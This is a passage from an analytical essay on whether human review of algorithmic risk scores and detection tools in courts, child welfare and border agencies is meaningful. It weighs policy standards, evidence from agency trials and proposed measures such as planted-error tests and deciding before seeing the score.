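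Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set out a stricter standard in September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, but these recommendations are not law.

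Many officials would struggle to meet the committee's standard, and it would be hard for an agency to show that its officials had met it. An official who has already seen a score cannot know what they would have thought without it.

### The American version of the argument

A White House memo from April 2025 requires US federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance for people to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memo defines a system as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Froude reports that the Department of Homeland Security used this wording to exclude several tools that the memo presumed to be high-impact, arguing that the department did not fully rely on their outputs.

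One example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department explained that the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". An agent who responds can easily see whether the item is a person or a cow, so human review should catch that kind of error. But Froude points out that the alerts determine where armed agents go, and any arrest follows from that. The alert is therefore still an important part of the process even though an agent makes the final decision, as the face match was in the Lipps case even though a detective made further inquiries.

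Froude goes too far in arguing that an output necessarily influences whoever sees it, since most of the Pennsylvania judges hardly noticed the outputs they received. The department makes the opposite mistake when it concludes that an output had little influence because a human made the decision.

Some state laws require even less. The SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some kind of "human involvement". Virginia's pretrial officers were already involved enough to change a tool's recommendation. Kentucky's 2025 law makes human review depend on the risk or type of use.

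### Green's two objections

Ben Green, who ran the laboratory experiments with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 oversight policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. They often override good advice, accept bad advice, and give more weight to whatever the tool emphasises.

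Much of the evidence behind that objection came from laboratory studies, and later evidence from agencies is more mixed. The bail estimates by Angelova and colleagues support Green. However, the Wisconsin judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the tool would have, and Colorado's child welfare teams may have protected children better with a score than without one.

Green also objects that human oversight makes bad tools acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough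 to do so.

Agencies also cite their staff's discretion to defend their tools. In 2019, Allegheny County claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers used their discretion. The claim turned out to have some support, but nobody outside the county had tested it at the time, and researchers had not yet published the evidence from the tool's software fault.

This objection would stand even if officials caught every error. Green argues that critics of face recognition or predictive policing object to the surveillance itself, and that better oversight would only make such tools harder to oppose. People who think the police should use face recognition will not be persuaded, but they disagree with the critics about policing, and measuring how often officials override the tools cannot settle that disagreement.

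### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, quoted by the EDPS, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement that protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure caused largely by other people's design choices. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green describes what happened after Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers had investigated badly, so the criticism had some basis. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

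Officials can also shift blame to the tool, as the Virginia pretrial agency did with its disclaimer. If they instead avoid blame by recommending detention, they protect themselves but harm the defendant.

### The case for a person in each decision

The most practical argument for case-by-case review is that officials sometimes know facts the tool cannot take into account. The Allegheny screener who knew that a high score was due to a father who was in jail could correct it without being better than the software at forecasting. Developers cannot anticipate every such fact, and a rule that bound officials to the score would prevent even obvious corrections.

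Another argument is that somebody has to answer for applying a general rule to a particular person. A defendant's lawyer can question an officer about why a form says "unemployed", and a court can reject the explanation. Elish's point limits what the official should answer for, but it does not defeat this argument. An officer can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an alibi, while the managers answer for buying an inaccurate system and allowing two minutes to check its output.

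The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy. Green cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A person facing jail may be owed a chance to speak to someone who can change the outcome, even if this makes predictions slightly less accurate on average.

Human review of a decision does not guarantee that the people affected are heard. Families reported to a child abuse hotline do not attend the screening meeting, and Polish jobseekers could not see which answers a counsellor had chosen for them. If dignity is the reason for human review, the law should give people the right to be heard before an AI-assisted decision, which Article 22C does not do. An agency could hold a proper hearing in each case and have separate auditors, with more time and better records, check the software for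 errors.

### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes instead that agencies justify a tool before using it. An agency would have to show that the tool is not one that should be banned, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement, and that the tool is accurate, fair and open to scrutiny. If officials are to oversee the tool, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and monitoring it once the tool is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology.

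The varied results from courts and hotlines are a good reason to require local evidence, but collecting it could be difficult. Suppose an agency wants to show that officials with a tool make errors in 8% of cases instead of 10%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires this many cases in each group:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

With 1,200 cases a month, the DBS could collect the 6,400 cases in less than six months. A rural agency with 100 cases a month would need more than five years, so small agencies would have to run trials together. Any trial would also work only if somebody could tell which decisions were wrong.

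Green would usually have people keep making the decisions until such evidence exists. That is sensible for a doubtful tool, but it may not be the cautious choice everywhere. If Angelova and colleagues are right, most of the judges they studied would have had fewer failures by following the algorithm without changing their release rates. A fair test would scrutinize existing human decisions as closely as the tool.

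Public approval carries a different risk. In Pennsylvania, public opposition made the sentencing tool less dangerous but also less useful.

### Planted errors

Some proposals would change the official's task instead. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. These tests address falling vigilance, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

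The EDPS paper gives no trial figures for the method, and officials in the agency trials were not deliberately given wrong scores. The closest evidence is research the paper cites, in which exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias.

Whether a bag contains a weapon is a matter of fact, but a risk score of 17 is not wrong just because no harm follows. An agency would therefore have to plant errors of fact, for example by deleting part of a family's history before calculating the score. It would also have to use a practice case or reveal the error before anyone acted on it. With about 100 planted errors, it could measure the share that workers catch to within ten percentage points. A worker who saw two a month would take about four years to see that many, so the test would suit offices better than individuals.

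Officials could score better on the test simply by overriding more outputs, right or wrong. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Before the test, officials catch 50 of the errors and override 45 correct outputs, leaving 95 errors. Afterwards, they catch 80 but override 90 correct outputs, leaving 110. Their score on the planted errors has risen from 50% to 80%, but their decisions are worse overall. The agency would also need to check how often they override correct outputs.

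### Deciding before seeing the score

Green cites laboratory experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing it, and calls the idea promising. This practice would also give an agency the evidence that the parliamentary committee's standard requires, because it would leave a record of what the official thought independently.

Evidence from agencies is less encouraging. Having staff decide before they see the algorithm's score can fail if they then follow the score selectively. In Douglas County, teams decided first and then explained away most of the scores that disagreed with them. Neither Colorado trial randomised whether teams decided before or after seeing the score, so the effect of the order is unknown.

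A county could test the order cheaply by randomising it between cases. It should count how often scores changed a decision and check whether those changes were right, because more changes don't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Reasons, second reviewers and override limits

Requiring written reasons is meant to make officials think and let others check their reasoning. Green lists this requirement, along with supervisor approval, among the practices that agencies already use and researchers still need to evaluate. Officials can meet the requirement with stock phrases, as some Kentucky judges did, or avoid it by accepting the algorithm's output when only overrides need a reason. The EDPS adds that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

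A second reviewer could check the first. The EDPS distinguishes a reviewer who sees the first official's decision from one who judges the case separately. If two people each miss 40% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 16% of errors. If the second trusts the first, the pair will still miss 40%, despite using twice as many reviewers. A second reviewer may also lack first-hand knowledge of the case, like the police supervisors who rated AI-assisted reports.

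Override limits rest on the belief that most overrides do harm. Research on federal supervision and bail partly supports that belief, but the trials did not test a limit. Virginia's 15% cap applies equally to officers who know something useful and officers who are guessing, and they can still make unrecorded overrides by changing an answer. Such a cap also conflicts with the guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. An agency that followed both would steer its staff towards a particular override rate, which they could reach without examining any case properly.

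### Time and feedback

Several officials who accepted outputs they distrusted had no time to do anything else. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time and cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias. The agency trials did not vary the time available, so they do not show how much extra time would help. It would probably help most where officials have a file to read, and least where they have little information besides the score.

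Managers can undo efforts to protect time for checking more easily than frontline staff can, because agencies often buy decision aids to save time. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically identified supposed overpayments to welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without proper review. To protect time for checking, an agency would have to lower its targets, not just tell staff to be careful.

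Angelova and colleagues suggest giving bail judges feedback on outcomes, but this is untested and could backfire. Judges would hear about released defendants who failed to return to court, but never about detained defendants who would have returned, so any bad news would give them a reason to detain more people.

A safer report would give rates for groups of similar defendants, including the successes. A judge might learn that 44 of the last 50 people released without a telephone number had come back to court. That could correct a mistaken belief about such defendants, although a judge who worries more about bad publicity from one case than about the overall record might still ignore it.

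### Better screens and explanations

Changes to an interface can have large effects on decisions. In Kentucky, a recommendation for leniency changed decisions even though the score stayed the same. But to improve oversight, a design has to help people tell good outputs from bad ones, rather than just make all outputs more or less persuasive.

The EDPS calls the belief that explanations improve oversight a flawed assumption, yet it also recommends explainable systems. The evidence it cites partly justifies this ambivalence. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. Other research found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was easy to follow and people had an incentive to get the answer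 right. Developers should therefore test each explanation with the officials who will use it, on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

Even a well-tested screen helps only the people who see it. Patrol officers would have seen a warning about uncertainty on the Dutch crime map only if an intelligence officer had copied it onto the briefing slide.

### Relations around the loop

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends as much on relationships between people as on the design of the system. These include relationships among the professionals who use a tool, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people they make decisions about. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising, Banks treats expertise as something people produce by working together rather than something each official has individually. A confident score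 or a fluent summary may therefore weaken oversight by making it seem unnecessary to ask a colleague.

This suits some problems that a better screen would not solve, such as the misunderstanding between police in Fargo and West Fargo, or the Dutch data scientists' lack of contact with the staff who used their predictions.

Banks offers a theory but does not test it, and closer relationships can also spread bad habits. Douglas County's caseworkers, for example, often helped one another dismiss a score. Banks wants professionals to maintain relationships even when they involve conflict. This condition is probably the important one, because a team that always agrees adds little to one person's judgement.

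An agency could test the idea by randomly assigning some teams a member whose job is to argue against their first decision, or by giving some offices regular meetings with the developers.
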